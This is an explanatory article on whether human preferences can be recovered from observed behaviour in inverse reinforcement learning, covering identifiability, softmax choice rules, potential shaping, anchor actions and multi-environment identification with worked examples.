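# Can human preferences be recovered from behaviour that carries less information than the model of them?

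## What it means to recover a preference from behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. The evidence may be a demonstration of a task, a log of everyday choices, or answers to questions such as "which of these two do you prefer?". The result is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each situation and action and serves as the model of the person's wants. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write such a function by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the work in economics and machine learning, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. When the evidence is a record of actions, the task is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a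 given reward to good behaviour.

Preferences are hard to recover from behaviour mainly because a reward function usually has more free parameters than the behaviour determines. Several accounts of what the person wants may then fit the same record equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

In choosing a route to work, a driver trades minutes against distance, hills, safety and scenery without stating how much each matters. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) estimated these weights from trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward function had 360 million parameters and the data contained 110 million trips. (Each trip contains many turns, so the two totals do not by themselves show a shortage of information.) The Google team measured how often the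 model's route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, it matched on 49.6% of trips, against 42.8% for a hand-designed baseline built on travel time and penalties. This improvement does not show how close the 360 million parameters are to what travellers want, because nobody had the true values to compare them with. The team also notes that several reward functions can produce the same trips.

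### States, policies and choice rules

Most of the theory uses a model called the Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation in which the person chooses, here the stretch of road the car is on. An *action* is one of the options open in that state, here a turn. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It does not include the reward. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead has about 35% of the weight of the same reward now. A person with reward function $r(s,a)$ tries to make the discounted total $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ large on average.

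A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Even unlimited observation of behaviour in one environment can reveal only the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the number of times the person took action $a$ in state $s$, divided by the number of visits to $s$, converges to $\pi(a\mid s)$ as the record grows, provided every state keeps recurring. Estimating the policy is therefore an ordinary statistical problem, but recovering the reward from the policy is a separate problem that remains even when the policy is known exactly.

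To take that step a learner needs a *choice rule*, an assumed link from reward function to behaviour. Choice rules usually work through the long-run worth of an action,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the worth of being in the next state. Under perfect optimisation the person always takes the action with the highest $Q$. Real records seldom look like that, since the same driver takes different roads on similar mornings. The common alternative is the noisy-optimal or *softmax* rule:

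$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how noisy the choices are. If two roads differ in reward by 1, the driver takes the better one 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and about 52% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the rule approaches perfect optimisation. Doubling both $\lambda$ and all the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the size of the rewards is meaningful only if the noise level is known.

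Economists and computer scientists derived this rule from different assumptions. Economists assume that the person optimises perfectly but responds to passing influences the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers assume that the person gets a bonus for keeping the choice random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts imply the same policy and distribution of observed behaviour when their scales match and the unseen influences average zero. No one could then tell from a log of actions which account is right, although the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a driver's detour was an accident or had a reason.

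For a comparison between two options the same idea gives the *Bradley-Terry* formula. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the total rewards of the options and $\beta$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(\beta G(A))}{\exp(\beta G(A)) + \exp(\beta G(B))} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))\big)}.$$

Comparisons depend only on the difference $G(A)-G(B)$, so they can't be used to determine the absolute level of reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that they inform the learner only about the range of options they cover.

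### Identification, and what the answer is for

A quantity is *identifiable* when each of its possible values would produce a different distribution of data, so unlimited data would determine it. It is *partially identifiable* when unlimited data would rule out some values but leave more than one. A set of reward functions that would all produce the same distribution of data is an *equivalence class*.

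Some of the differences inside such a class are harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four states with rewards of either (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A perfect optimiser behaves identically under both in every possible environment, just as nobody's decisions change when accounts switch from dollars to cents. They call this representational ambiguity and consider it superficial. They are worried about experimental ambiguity, where two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the observed environment but would produce different behaviour in others.

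Whether a class of reward functions is too wide depends on what the learner will use it for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would generate and $g(R)$ be what the learner wants to compute from $R$, such as a plan. The data suffice exactly when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$. The learner can then compute $g(R)$ even if the data never determine $R$ itself.

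Suppose the only flat road in a commuter's town also runs along the river, and she takes it most mornings. A reward function based on a taste for flat ground explains this, and so does one based on a taste for the view. In this case, a method can meet some of the three goals of preference recovery without meeting them all.

The easiest task is predicting her behaviour in the same setting. Either reward function works, but neither is needed, since a table of how often she takes each road predicts just as well. Acting well for her in a new setting requires more information. In a town where the flat road runs inland and the river road is steep, an assistant has to decide between the two explanations, and if it chooses the wrong one it will send her down the wrong road. This is the problem of *transfer*, and it is the usual reason for wanting a reward function instead of a policy. Rawat and Rust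 describe a study of the Danish car market, where the tax on new cars was very high and had hardly varied. The study estimated people's preferences under that tax and then used them to compute the effects of lower rates, which could not have been done from a summary of past purchases.

Recovering a person's true reward function is the most demanding goal. A psychologist studying motives wants it even if no decision depends on it, and an economist needs at least part of it to say how much better off a new road would make that person. Many researchers settle for less. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should aim only to find the class of reward functions that agree in every task, because that is enough for perfect generalisation to new tasks. This class is much narrower than the set of reward functions consistent with behaviour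 in a single environment, and their argument does not apply to the wider set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that many algorithms ignored the ambiguity without harm in their original applications, but problems appeared when researchers used a recovered reward in a new environment.

### Three senses of "low-dimensional"

Behavioural data can be limited because each observation reveals little, as when a person answers only yes or no, or because there are few observations. The data may also contain fewer independent quantities than the model has parameters, no matter how many observations are collected. The commuter's case is small enough to work through all three problems by hand.

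Give her two unknown weights, $w_f$ for a flat road and $w_v$ for a river view, treat each trip as a single choice, and assume the softmax rule with $\lambda = 1$. In her own town she chooses between the flat river road and a hilly inland road, and takes the river road on 88% of mornings. The logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is about 2, so

$$w_f + w_v = 2.$$

The solutions form a line. The weights could be (2, 0), or (0, 2), or (5, −3), which describes someone who loves flat ground and dislikes the river. If the town builds a second river road with twice as much of both features, the new data will give $2w_f + 2w_v = 4$, which is the same line again. Now let her spend some weeks in the other town, where the flat road runs inland. There she takes the flat road on 73% of mornings, and the odds give

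$$w_f - w_v = 1.$$

The two lines cross at one point, $w_f = 1.5$ and $w_v = 0.5$. Each morning supplied only a yes or no in both towns, so whether the unknowns could be recovered depended on the number of independent equations, not on how much information each observation carried. A *rank condition* is a test of whether the data supply enough independent equations to fix all the unknowns.

A small sample causes a different problem, because it leaves the sum $w_f + w_v$ itself uncertain. If the 88% came from 22 mornings out of 25, the sum could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2, and the line would become a broad band. Ten thousand mornings would shrink the uncertainty to about 0.06 either way. More data narrows the band towards the line but never to a single pair of weights.

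Yes-or-no choices can yield an equation only because the choice rule converts a frequency into a magnitude. If the commuter never wavered, she would take the river road every day, and we could infer from the record only that $w_f + w_v$ is positive. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise leave less ambiguity than comparisons with no noise, because the error rate indicates how strongly one option is preferred to the other. They also warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If people's errors follow some other pattern, the equation can still be solved, but its right-hand side is wrong.

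Larger problems often have fewer equations than unknowns by construction. Cao and colleagues count both for a single environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions. The reward function has $n \times k$ unknown values, but the policy supplies only $n \times (k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. With ten states and three actions, there are thirty unknowns and twenty equations, so ten values remain free even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. The same counting applies to games in which one player leads and another responds. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a single fixed pair of policies cannot reveal a follower's reward with $d$ unknown weights unless the follower has at least $d+1$ actions.

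### Where the question came from

The problem is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a fixed rule for steering a system, and asked for all the performance measures, possibly many, under which that law would be best. He answered the question for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable.

Economists had been inferring tastes from purchases for longer, following the work on revealed preference that Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s. Cao and colleagues recount that in the 1970s others began trying to recover utility functions from observed decisions, first for choices with immediate outcomes and then for decisions that unfold over time. Daniel McFadden used the softmax formula in his work on discrete choice, and John Rust extended this approach to sequences of choices, in a well-known application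 to the replacement of bus engines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces current methods for training language models on people's comparisons directly back to this work.

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour for machine learning in 1998, and observed that it has no unique solution. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. To get a single answer, they proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule is reasonable, but it comes from the algorithm's designers and adds no information about the person.

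### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems can establish what unlimited data would reveal, but only after assuming a choice rule. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal and rarely follow a softmax rule. When the person's real choice rule lies outside the family of models the learner considers, the model is *misspecified*, and a proof of identifiability no longer guarantees that the answer is right. Separate theorems are needed for the case where the rule is unknown.

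In a simulation, the researcher writes the true reward function and can measure exactly how far the recovered one is from it. But the simulated agent follows a rule the researcher chose, so the result applies to people only as far as that rule describes them. Studies of people use real behaviour, but the true reward function is almost never available, which is why the Google team had to score routes rather than preferences. An experimenter can partly solve this by paying participants for points, which fixes one reward they ought to pursue, but participants may also care about effort, boredom or pleasing the experimenter, and the experimenter does not set how much these matter to them.

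## Mathematical results: one environment and a known choice rule

Recovery should be easiest when the observer knows everything except the reward: the environment, the discount factor $\gamma$, the noise level $\lambda$, the policy, and that the person follows the softmax rule. Cao and colleagues showed that infinitely many reward functions always remain possible in this case, and derived a short formula that describes exactly those functions.

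### Every reward function behind one policy

By the definition of $V$, the denominator of the softmax rule equals $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$. The rule therefore shortens to $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The observer can compute the left-hand side. On the right, $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next state. Writing that out and solving for the reward gives

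$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \;+\; v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the worth of being in state $s$. Anyone who knew $v$ could read the reward straight off this line. But the policy contains no information about $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can pick any numbers at all for $v$, compute $r$ from the formula, and get a reward function under which a softmax agent behaves exactly as observed.

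The algebra so far shows only that the true reward has this form for some $v$. To show that every $v$ works, let $V^*$ be the worth of each state to an agent who really has the computed reward, and let $g(s)=(V^*(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be the scaled gap between that and the number the observer picked. Substituting the formula for $r$ into the definition of $V$ leaves

$$\exp g(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

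The right-hand side is an average, so it cannot exceed $\exp(\gamma \max g)$ in the state where $g$ is largest. This gives $\max g\le\gamma\max g$, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the largest gap is at most zero. The same argument in the state where $g$ is smallest shows that the smallest gap is at least zero. So the gap is zero in every state, and the invented $v$ is the agent's actual valuation.

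The parameter count in the previous section left $n$ numbers free, because there were $nk$ unknown rewards and only $n(k-1)$ independent observations. The theorem shows that these are the $n$ values $v(s)$, one for each state. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is in total, but the observer cannot split that total into the action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to. One of the $n$ free numbers is harmless, since adding a constant $c$ to every $v(s)$ only raises every reward by $(1-\gamma)c$, but the other $n-1$ can matter.

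Cao and colleagues also ran the inference numerically, with ten states, five actions and a randomly generated true reward. Starting from six random points, the search found reward functions that reproduced the true policy with errors on the order of one part in ten thousand but did not match the true reward. Sampling error could not have caused the mismatch, because the search used the exact policy and transition probabilities.

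The theorem implies that a softmax agent with an unrestricted reward function can account for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. A perfect fit to a person's choice frequencies in one environment is therefore no evidence that the person follows the softmax rule or that the assumed $\gamma$ is right.

### A worked example

A student works either in the library (state 1) or at home (state 2). Every hour she chooses "stay" or "move", and moving takes her to the other place. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. She stays 80% of the time when she is in the library and 50% of the time when she is at home. Two choices of $v$ give these reward functions:

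| | Library, stay | Library, move | Home, stay | Home, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, from $v=(0,0)$ | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Reward B, from $v=(10,0)$ | 0.78 | 8.39 | −0.69 | −9.69 |

A student with reward A mildly dislikes leaving the library, while a student with reward B loves leaving it and hates the trip back. Yet both behave the same way. Under reward B, staying in the library gives her 0.78 now and keeps her in a place worth 10, or 9 after discounting, for a total of 9.78. Leaving gives her 8.39 and takes her to a place worth nothing. The difference is 1.39, exactly as under reward A, which makes the odds four to one in favour of staying.

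Now suppose the road home closes, so that setting out from the library brings her back to it. Both actions lead to the same place, so her choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. She would stay 80% of the time under reward A but about 0.05% of the time under reward B, which gives a higher immediate reward for setting out than for staying.

More extreme predictions are also possible. With the road closed, the difference between staying and leaving is $1.39-0.9\,(v(1)-v(2))$, and the observer may pick any $v$. If $v(1)$ exceeds $v(2)$ by 1, she stays 62% of the time, and if it exceeds it by 1.54, she stays half the time. Even an endless record of her behaviour before the closure would place no limit on the prediction.

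Reward A, which an observer might choose because it looks moderate, is only the logarithm of her choice frequencies. A softmax agent with that reward values every state at zero and repeats the old frequencies however the roads change, so the reward function has no advantage over a table of past behaviour. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly choose this kind of reward, because under the formula they start from, the demonstrator does not look ahead.

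### Potential shaping

Rewards A and B differ by payments that cancel out. The student receives 10 at the start of every hour she spends in the library. In any hour, wherever she spends it, she pays 9 if she will start the next one in the library. Since 9 now is worth the same as 10 an hour later, each charge cancels the payment that follows it. Whatever she does, she ends up 10 better off if she starts in the library and no better off if she starts at home.

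The general form is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along any path the terms cancel in pairs, and the discounted total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can affect it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Setting $\Phi=-v$ turns the formula of Cao and colleagues into a shaping of $\lambda\log\pi$, so shaping is the only ambiguity that a softmax agent leaves in one environment. Kang states that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term averaged over the next state.

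Shaping is harmless in every environment, but reward B failed when the road closed because its shaping term was averaged over where each action used to lead. The scheme subtracts 9 when the student *arrives* in the library. Reward B is attached to actions, and when the observer computed it, moving never led to the library, so nothing was subtracted for moving. After the closure, moving does lead there. If the 9 were subtracted on arrival, the reward for moving would be $8.39-9=-0.61$ and the reward for staying would still be 0.78. The difference would again be 1.39, and she would stay 80% of the time. A shaped reward function thus remains valid when the environment changes if it records where each action ended up, but not if the old destinations are built into it.

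Recording destinations still does not solve the observer's problem. Before the closure, nobody saw the student set out from the library and arrive back in it, so the data contain no information about how much she values that event.

Some algorithms try to learn the division between reward and potential instead of assuming it. In adversarial IRL, introduced by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2017, a classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from an imitator's. Its score is the sum of two parts, one meant as the reward and one as the potential. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely, the whole score equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This contains the same information as the table of choice frequencies, and dividing it correctly requires further assumptions about the reward and the environment.

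### Steering with quadratic costs

Kalman's 1964 question concerned continuous systems, where the same shortage is easy to count. Suppose $n$ numbers describe the state of a machine and a person steers it with $m$ controls. Suppose also that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the controls, and that the person minimises a quadratic cost. The best rule then sets each control to a weighted sum of the state variables. An observer of that rule learns $m\times n$ weights. The cost of the state is a symmetric matrix with $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries.

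Balancing a pole on a cart involves four state variables (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and its rate of turn) and one control, the push. The observer learns 4 numbers but needs to recover 10, so at least 6 remain free, even if the penalty on pushing is known. Three controls would supply 12 numbers, which is enough by count, but some of the equations could be redundant.

A smaller case shows where the freedom comes from. A puck slides on a frictionless track at position $x$ with speed $\dot x$, and a player applies the force $u=-x-2\dot x$ to bring it to rest at zero. This force minimises the accumulated cost

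$$x^2+2\dot x^2+2c\,x\dot x+u^2$$

for every $c$ between about −1.41 and 1.41. The player may strongly dislike fast movement away from the centre, or may not mind it at all, and the forces will be identical. The reason is that $2x\dot x$ is the rate at which $x^2$ changes. Added up over the whole motion it comes to minus the square of the starting position, which no force can alter. The unidentifiable entry of the cost matrix is potential shaping once more.

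Even when the controls are noisy, behaviour carries too little information to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues analyse a noisy agent with one state variable and one control. Her actions follow a normal distribution described by three numbers: the slope and intercept of the average action, and the spread. A quadratic reward has six coefficients, so three remain free, one of which only shifts the reward by a constant. Restricting the reward to quadratic functions therefore reduces the freedom to the three coefficients of a quadratic $v$, but the observer still has no information about them.

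### Why a flawless agent reveals less

As the commuter's case showed, a noisy agent's choice frequencies supply equations, while a perfect optimiser's actions supply only inequalities. The loss is large. For any set of observed actions, consider a reward function that pays 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action. Taking the observed action every time is then the best plan, whatever the person really wanted. (Cao and colleagues allow the payment to vary freely between states. That works for one-off choices, but someone who plans ahead may give up a small payment to reach a state with much larger ones.)

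Skalse and colleagues describe the whole class. You can build a member of it by choosing any worth for each state, making the best actions achieve exactly that worth, and making every other action fall short of it by any positive amount. With one best action in each state, this gives $n$ free values and $n(k-1)$ free shortfalls, as many as the $nk$ unknowns. In a problem the size of the ten-state simulation, a softmax agent leaves 10 dimensions free and a perfect optimiser leaves all 50, although the requirement that shortfalls be positive confines the solutions to a region of that space.

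Noise helps only if the rate of mistakes depends on what is at stake. Suppose a person picks the best action except on one occasion in ten, when she picks at random. Her mistakes are as common when the stakes are high as when they are trivial, so they add nothing to what a flawless agent would reveal. Even noise that does depend on the stakes can be too rare to use. At $\lambda=0.1$, an option that is worse by 1 than its only rival is chosen about once in 22,000 choices. In theory the observer can still measure the difference exactly, but few records of human behaviour contain that many choices in one situation.

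### The same model in economics, and the anchor action

Economists reached these limits first, in the *dynamic discrete choice* models that Kang proved equivalent in behaviour to the softmax model. The models match because economists assume that the passing influences the observer cannot see follow a Gumbel distribution. Someone who takes an unlikely option must have had an unusually strong reason at that moment. If the Gumbel influences have unit scale and zero average, the influence in favour of an option averages exactly $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ on the occasions when the person takes it. In the machine-learning version, the bonus for keeping choices random has the same value for that option. The student leaves the library 20% of the time, so the economist's average hidden reason for leaving and the computer scientist's randomness bonus are both 1.61.

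Theorems about one model therefore hold for the other. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002, for discrete choice models, that one policy determines the reward only up to a potential. They also gave the standard remedy, in which the analyst picks one action in every state, the *anchor action*, and sets its reward in advance, usually at zero. This supplies the $n$ missing numbers.

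The recovery then takes three steps. Ratios of choice probabilities give the differences in $Q$ between each action and the anchor. At the anchor action $a_s$ itself the reward is zero, so the formula turns into an equation for the worth of the states alone:

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s')-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

These are $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, and because $\gamma$ is below 1 they have exactly one solution. The analyst then uses $V$ to compute $Q$, and then every remaining reward.

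Suppose the analyst assumes that the student's reward for staying put is zero in both places. The equations then give the library a value of 2.23 and home a value of 6.93, which imply a reward of −5.62 for leaving the library and 4.23 for leaving home. A second analyst assumes instead that the reward for moving is zero. The same data then imply that the reward for staying an hour is 0.95 in the library and 0.43 at home. Each assumption gives a unique set of rewards, and both sets fit the data perfectly. When the road closes, the first analyst will predict that the student stays 99.6% of the time, and the second will predict 72%.

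Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it leaves the model free to fit any policy. This is correct for behaviour in the observed environment but misleading for predictions after the environment changes, because the choice of anchor then alters the forecast and no amount of data from the original environment can correct it. The assumed discount factor matters in the same way. If the first analyst used $\gamma=0.5$ instead of 0.9, the inferred penalty for leaving the library would drop from 5.62 to 1.86.

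An anchor is therefore only as reliable as the outside knowledge behind it. In Kang's example, the bus-engine model, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies the cost of a new one, which a garage can get from its invoices. To recover a person's wants in general, the observer would need every situation to include an option whose worth to the person is already known, and everyday behaviour rarely offers one.

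### Which data leave less open

Evidence about preferences can come from sources other than actions. Skalse and colleagues compare several sources by what each would leave undetermined even with unlimited data. Source A is *no more ambiguous* than source B if every pair of reward functions that cannot be distinguished with data from A also cannot be distinguished with data from B. The table below lists the sources from least to most ambiguous, for one environment. A *run* is a course of behaviour from a starting state onward, and "noisy" means noise of the Bradley-Terry form.

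| Data in unlimited supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, however short | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| The exact total reward of every run | Also: shaping that leaves every total unchanged, and rewards in places no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | Also: shaping that shifts every total by the same constant |
| Actions of a softmax agent | Also: all other shaping, and redistribution of reward among possible next states |
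| Actions of a perfect optimiser | Every change that keeps the same actions best in the states the agent visits |

Comparing short stretches works so well because a person can compare a single step with doing nothing, and the error rate in that comparison gives the value of the step. Real comparisons are rarely that fine-grained. When people compare only whole runs, the observer cannot tell when in a run the reward arrived.

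*Redistribution* arises when an action has several possible results. Suppose a motorway is clear half the time and jammed half the time. A driver who values a clear run at 4 and a jam at 0 gets an average reward of 2 from taking the motorway, as does a driver who values both at 2. The two drivers will take it equally often, because their choice depends only on the average.

Noiseless comparisons do not fit into this sequence. They reveal the order of the runs but not how much better one is than another, and order is not enough to choose between gambles. If three runs are worth 3, 2 and 0, a person should prefer the middle one to an even chance of the best or the worst, which averages 1.5. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, she should take the gamble. The order is the same in both cases. When actions have uncertain results, an observer with only noiseless comparisons could therefore choose the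 wrong plan, even in the environment the data came from.

Skalse and colleagues prove two further facts about such orderings. If an object such as a policy leaves preferences ambiguous, so does everything computed from it, and a better algorithm cannot recover the missing information. If neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. They note that this gain is usually small in a single environment, because most sources share the same kinds of ambiguity, and they expect a larger gain from data collected in several environments.

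### When the ambiguity matters

Suppose the student asks an assistant to plan her day in the environment where it observed her. The assistant needs only the best plan, and all the reward functions compatible with her softmax behaviour give the same one. Under both reward A and reward B, the best plan without noise is to go to the library if she is at home and to stay if she is already there. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, a softmax agent's actions contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

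The guarantee assumes that the choice rule is correct. A related rule in the IRL literature describes a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, who makes noisy choices but plans as if her future choices would be free of noise. This rule leaves the same kinds of ambiguity but leads to a different class of reward functions. Under it, the student's even split at home means she does not care whether she stays or goes, so the assistant has no reason to send her to the library.

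The ambiguity may not matter either if an engineer only wants a machine to copy an expert. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred preferences don't have to match the expert's true intentions, as long as they help the machine imitate the expert.

The ambiguity does harm when a reward function learned in one environment is used in another. Skalse and colleagues prove this result for reward functions that may depend on the next state, and it holds for any true reward function and any old and new environments. Suppose we choose an arbitrary number for each state and action whose consequences differ between the two environments. Some reward function then matches the old data exactly and gives those numbers as the expected rewards in the new environment.

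In the motorway example, the old data fix the average of the two rewards at 2. A new lane then makes the road clear 90% of the time. If the rewards are 4 for a clear run and 0 for a jam, the expected reward rises to 3.6. If both are 2, it stays at 2. If they are −16 for a clear run and 20 for a jam, which fits the old data just as well, it falls to −12.4.

The theorem implies that the data would not rule out an implausible reward function, such as one in which a driver wants to be stuck in traffic jams. A learner need not pick that reward, but what rules it out is the learner's design, such as a bias towards small or simple reward functions. The quality of the forecast then depends on how well that bias suits people.

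The result is this strong because it lets rewards depend on the next state. In a problem with ten states and five actions, such a reward function has 500 numbers, and the policy fixes 40 combinations of them. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible and the unknowns shrink to the ten values of $v$, nine of which matter. These unknowns still make the forecast for the closed road arbitrary, but there are few enough of them that behaviour in a second environment could supply the missing equations.

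## Mathematical results: several environments and added restrictions

The student's behaviour in one environment left one important number undetermined, $v(1)-v(2)$, which is how much more she values the library than home. An observer can try to find it by watching her in a second environment, where her choices depend on $v$ differently, or by making an assumption about the reward function that rules out most of the candidates.

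### The same reward in two environments

Take two softmax agents with the same reward function $r(s,a)$ but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They may also be one person observed twice. The reward formula holds for each of them, and because the reward is the same, the two versions must be equal:

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s')+\tilde v(s).$$

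Tildes on the right-hand side denote the second agent. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, the values of $v$ and $\tilde v$. For example, ten states and five actions give 50 equations in 20 unknowns.

Having enough equations does not help if they repeat one another, as they do when the two environments are identical. Cao and colleagues therefore call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if

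$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s, a$$

can hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. A solution of this equation is a change to the two valuations that alters both versions of the reward equally, so the data could never reveal it. Their theorem states that for a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward function fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

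The closed road supplies such a pair. After the closure, both actions in the library lead back to the library, while nothing changes at home. Suppose the student now stays put on 62% of her hours in the library and 40% of her hours at home. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, each reward has two expressions:

| | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Library, stay | $-0.22+0.1\,v(1)$ | $-0.48+0.1\,\tilde v(1)$ |
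| Library, move | $-1.61+v(1)-0.9\,v(2)$ | $-0.97+0.1\,\tilde v(1)$ |
| Home, stay | $-0.69+0.1\,v(2)$ | $-0.91+0.1\,\tilde v(2)$ |
| Home, move | $-0.69+v(2)-0.9\,v(1)$ | $-0.52+\tilde v(2)-0.9\,\tilde v(1)$ |

Subtracting the second row from the first removes $\tilde v(1)$ and leaves $1.39-0.9\,(v(1)-v(2))=0.49$, so $v(1)-v(2)=1$. If we set $v(2)=0$, the four rewards are −0.12, −0.61, −0.69 and −1.59. The only remaining freedom is to raise both values of $v$ by a constant $c$, which raises every reward by $0.1c$.

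The observer recovered the rewards without using her choices at home after the closure. Those rewards imply that she will stay there 40% of the time, so her actual choices there serve as a check. If she had stayed at home 60% of the time, no reward function would have fitted both records. Larger problems provide more checks. With ten states and five actions, 19 equations identify the rewards and the other 31 test the assumptions.

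A change in the discount factor can replace the change in the roads. With the road open, a student with the same rewards who cared only about the present hour would stay in the library 62% of the time and at home 71% of the time. Comparing her with the original student again gives $v(1)-v(2)=1$. Cao and colleagues tried this in the simulation with ten states and five actions, where the search had failed with a single policy. Given the policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

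They also return to the quadratic rewards of the previous section. One agent's behaviour leaves two coefficients undetermined, besides the constant, and varying each one gives a line of possible rewards. A second agent with a different discount factor gives lines in other directions, and the lines cross at one point, as the commuter's two lines did.

### When the learner chooses the environments

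A perfect optimiser's behaviour shows only which action is best, so it supplies no equations. Amin and Singh show that observing the agent in well-chosen environments can make up for this by eliminating experimental ambiguity. No experiment can remove what they call representational ambiguity, which includes the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything.

Their learner can impose any transition probabilities on $d$ states and assumes that reward depends only on the state. It first pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair, which reveals the better of the two. One environment tests all the pairs at once, halving the number of candidates for the best state. The learner repeats this until it finds the best state, and finds the worst in the same way. In every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there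 and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjusting $\alpha$ until the agent switches locates that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each new environment halves the remaining uncertainty for all the states at once.

The number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about twenty are enough. Because the agent never errs, the learner infers the magnitudes from the probabilities in the gambles, not from the error rate as with the commuter. The learner must therefore control those probabilities exactly, and the agent must weigh them correctly.

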